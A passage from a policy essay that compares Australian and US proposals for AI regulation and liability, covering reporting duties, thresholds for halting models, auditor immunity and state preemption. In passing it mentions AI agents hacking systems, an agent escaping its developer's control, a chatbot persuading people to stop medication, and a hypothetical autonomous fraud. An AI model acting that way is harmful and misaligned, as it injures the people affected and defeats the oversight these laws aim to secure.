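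A regulator could demand that evidence without proving a crime or waiting for fifty deaths. In November, Albanese announced such a regulator for Australia, along with mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned AI behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). HeadTopics reports that companies would get some protection from penalties if they reported promptly.

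The Australian government will also consider a standalone offence of failing to prevent harm, which HeadTopics describes as an option for egregious breaches of the new rules. That suggests a sensible order, with the regulator handling most contained incidents and prosecutors stepping in when a company conceals one or ignores repeated warnings. The government hasn't said how quickly companies must report. OpenAI sent its email at least 29 days after recording the Medicare incident, and the portal stayed online for another five days with the flaw the agent had used.

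## 2025 to 2026: thresholds in the bills before Congress

The United States has no federal AI regulator like the one Albanese announced for Australia. Members of Congress proposed many AI bills in 2025 and 2026, but Congress had enacted none of those in the table by 1 December 2026. None of the proposals that would help injured people sue is known to require a minimum number of victims. Among the proposals that would let the government halt a model, the two with the most detailed thresholds use the figures from California's SB 53.

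| Proposal | Status | Minimum scale |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced, September 2025 | None, for lawsuits |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced, September 2025 | None, for blocking a release |
| Senator Blackburn's draft | Discussion draft, March 2026 | None, for lawsuits |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, July 2026 | More than 50 people or $1 billion, for halting a model |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Only reported, September 2026 | "Catastrophic risks", for blocking a release |
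| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced, October 2026 | Hacking damage or loss, for lawsuits and prosecutions |
| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | None known, for lawsuits |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Outline, October 2026 | Kinds of danger, with no number, for safety standards |
| Anthropic's AEGIS Act | Private draft, reported October 2026 | More than 50 people or $1 billion, for halting a model |

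### The right to sue

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. According to Mondaq, individuals, class-action plaintiffs, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General would have four years to sue in federal court. They could base their claims on defective design, failure to warn, a broken promise about the product or strict liability. To prove a defective design, they would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible.

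Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes the bill's reasonable-care standard and its definition of harm, which includes emotional distress and a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The families of the sixty people whom a chatbot persuaded to stop their medication could therefore each sue without having to show a minimum number of deaths.

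The bill covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, so a start-up with a budgeting app would face the same law as OpenAI. This partly supports Reason's complaint that developers would spend their time "bubble-wrapping" their tools. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment if the victim sued afterwards. Mondaq notes that this may be unfair to developers. Families who have already sued might have to start again.

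A company that only deploys someone else's system could usually leave the case if the developer was solvent and subject to the court's jurisdiction. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the deployer might have to stay in the case and defend itself, which would help victims who could not collect from the developer.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act goes further in some ways. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) explains that claimants could sue for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty. They wouldn't need to prove that a better design existed if the actual one was "manifestly unreasonable". The draft also covers financial and reputational harm, so patients could sue for the money if an agent drained their bank accounts, even though negligence law might not help them.

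Representative Lori Trahan released her draft CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A third party could be a patient in the hospital blackout who had never used the model, or a company like Hugging Face. How much the bill helps them will depend on whether it removes the need to prove carelessness or only confirms that the developer owes them a duty of care.

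### The September hearing on hacking

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that at a hearing of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on 30 September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Hawley said at the hearing that the law should treat agents as products when assigning responsibility for harm.

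A week later, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the main federal hacking law to AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

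OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to deny knowing about that ability in their 2026 incidents, because most of the incidents happened while they were testing it. The dispute would be about their safeguards, as it would under Slabe's proposed offence. Under this bill, though, prosecutors would presumably have to prove that the company was not careful, whereas Slabe's offence would put the burden of proof on the company.

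The existing hacking law requires a loss of at least $5,000 for many lawsuits. If the new bill keeps that minimum, a victim could sue over a loss far below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold.

### When the Commerce Secretary could halt a model

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Act defines "catastrophic risk" almost exactly as SB 53 does, with the same numerical thresholds, a single-incident rule and similar pathways. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. It also counts any help that isn't publicly available in connection with a weapon, even if it falls short of expert level.

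Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, a model could pose a "present" risk today even if the disaster was years away. A developer would object that this reading makes the word "imminent" pointless. The bill doesn't set a minimum probability.

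The deadlines are tight. Suppose an auditor concludes on 1 March that a new model could shut down hospital networks by itself:

- The auditor must alert the Secretary by 4 March.
- On 5 March the Secretary issues a provisional order, without advance notice because the danger is urgent.
- The developer has until 15 March to ask for a hearing.
- The Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, until 14 April.
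- The provisional order lapses on 19 April.

The Secretary would have only those last five days to issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, because a second provisional order would require materially different facts. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

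An order also achieves little if the developer can't shut its model down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a separate bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut them down.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach to halting a model. A developer couldn't release an advanced model until the Energy Department had tested and approved it, so the government wouldn't have to predict a particular number of deaths to block a release. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The requirement would catch dangers that nobody had listed, but it would also delay harmless models.

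### A lenient benchmark and an immune auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers must hire a federally licensed auditor to assess whether their precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That benchmark could be very lenient. A model with $50 billion of benefits and a 1 percent chance of killing 1,000 people would pass easily, because its expected harm would be $100 million at $10 million per life.

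Negligence law is more demanding than the federal benchmark. If a $5 million safeguard would have cut a model's expected harm from $100 million to $50 million, a jury could find the developer negligent for leaving it out, even though the model met the benchmark.

The bill also makes licensed auditors immune from claims over losses that result when a catastrophic risk materializes. If a careless auditor approved the hospital agent and 60 people died, the families couldn't sue the auditor for negligence. If only 45 people were killed or hurt, the immunity probably wouldn't apply, but the victims or their families would still have to show that the auditor owed them a duty. Like Illinois's SB 3444, the bill has the odd effect that more victims mean less liability, but it doesn't protect the developer.

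The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that followed the rules can't be guilty of wilful misconduct. The exception also doesn't cover financial losses, so a company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not recover any of it from the auditor.

Auditors have a reasonable case for some protection, because one missed flaw could ruin a firm and few firms would accept that risk. The government can also revoke the licence of an auditor whose approved models turn out to be unsafe. But Trout wanted insurers to inspect developers because insurers would lose money in a disaster, and an immune auditor wouldn't lose money.

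### What happens to state law

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Those states could argue from the word "new" that laws already in force can stay.

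In return, state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A violation that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million under SB 53. The federal reporting duty is also broader, since it covers any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have been reportable under it.

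Victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. A state could probably also adopt the ARCH Act, which targets developers but makes them pay for harm and doesn't regulate disclosure, audits or reporting.

An earlier draft would have gone further by stopping states for three years from regulating how developers build models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan later split that draft into 11 bills. The administration had already tried to discourage state AI laws with a December 2025 executive order that threatened to withhold federal broadband money, but that effort stalled in the courts.

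### A federal duty of care

In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September but had published no text by the middle of the month. Stan (2026) relays reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. Cruz has mentioned biological and nuclear threats, but no threshold in deaths or dollars has emerged.

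Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable". The bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

This combination could be the most dangerous preemption proposal for victims. State negligence law itself imposes a duty of care. If Congress created a federal duty for catastrophic risks and overrode state law on the same risks, developers would argue that victims could no longer rely on the state duty. Residents near Three Mile Island lost a similar argument in 1991, when a court replaced Pennsylvania's ordinary standard of care with federal safety regulations. The senators could prevent this by adding a sentence that preserves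 claims for damages.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own outline on the same day as the CLAIM Act. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the outline covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and agents that escape secure tests. It sets no minimum number of victims, so it would cover an escape like the one before the Hugging Face attack without anyone having to estimate possible deaths.

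Under Cantwell's proposal, independent auditors would check that models met federal standards before release. She also wants what IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* calls "legal accountability for foreseeable harms", but this doesn't specify who could sue or what they would have to prove.

Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes the outline's reliance on the standards agency NIST, whose guidance is usually voluntary. That seems optimistic, since a standard isn't voluntary if a developer must pass an audit against it before releasing a model. Cato also regrets that the outline doesn't address differing state laws, so on its face the outline would leave SB 53 and the other state laws in place.

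### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill, the AEGIS Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the threshold for halting a model as a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

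Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend the decision later. The delay need not be long, since a judge can act within hours in an emergency. The bigger difference is who has to be convinced, because under the FRONTIER Act the court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, while under Anthropic's draft the judge would apparently have to decide whether a disaster that has never happened was imminent.

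Requiring a judge's involvement protects developers from a government that misuses its power. Anthropic has a direct interest in that protection because the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

Anthropic's draft bill wouldn't let the government stop the release of a model that might kill only a few people. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't regulate such a model, or one that enables fraud. The first objection is too broad, because the draft would also require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, submit to outside evaluation and report serious incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

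The complaint about fraud is stronger. Suppose a model runs a scam by itself and takes $3,000 from each of 400,000 pensioners, or $1.2 billion in total. The FRONTIER Act includes autonomous theft by deception, so the Secretary might be able to act if the whole scam counted as one incident. Anthropic's reported list doesn't include fraud, so the amount stolen wouldn't matter unless the model had also hacked into accounts or escaped its developer's control.

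Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Does the threshold leave liability alone?

Anthropic's best answer to these critics is that the threshold limits only the power to halt a model and doesn't absolve a company of liability. It makes sense to reserve emergency orders for the largest risks and let victims sue over the rest, because damages do little to deter disasters that would cost more than the developer could pay.

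The reported preemption clause mostly supports that answer. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes it as overriding state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and critical incident reports. Negligence and products liability aren't on that list, so victims' families could still sue whether a blackout killed sixty people or one.

In a 2008 case about a heart catheter, however, the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on differing state "requirements" also blocked common-law claims. If Anthropic's draft uses a similar word, a developer could argue that a claim for failing to warn the public about test results amounts to a state rule on risk disclosure. The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by expressly preserving generally applicable law. A clause preserving all claims for damages would make Anthropic's answer much more convincing.

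Victims would also lose some indirect help from state law. They could no longer cite a breach of SB 53's reporting duty as evidence of negligence, or rely on an audit that Illinois had required. Federal duties could replace much of this help if the reports are public or available to victims in court.

A ban on action by other federal agencies is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's answer. The FRONTIER Act's similar ban applies only to restrictions based on an imminent catastrophic risk, but CNA's account of Anthropic's draft doesn't mention that limit. Without it, a consumer protection agency might be unable to suspend a model that was cheating thousands of people. The victims could sue, but the model would stay in use during the lawsuit.

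### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Cantwell could then return as chair of the Commerce Committee. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the party plans bills on independent testing and consumer protection, and may clarify when AI companies are liable for harm.

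Obernolte told a conference that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Trahan is now rewriting it, and Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. California could then keep stricter rules or lower its threshold of 50 victims. She would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

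Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session begins in January. Democrats would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. President Trump has said existing powers are adequate, which suggests he would veto new rules for AI. To override a veto if every member votes, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.
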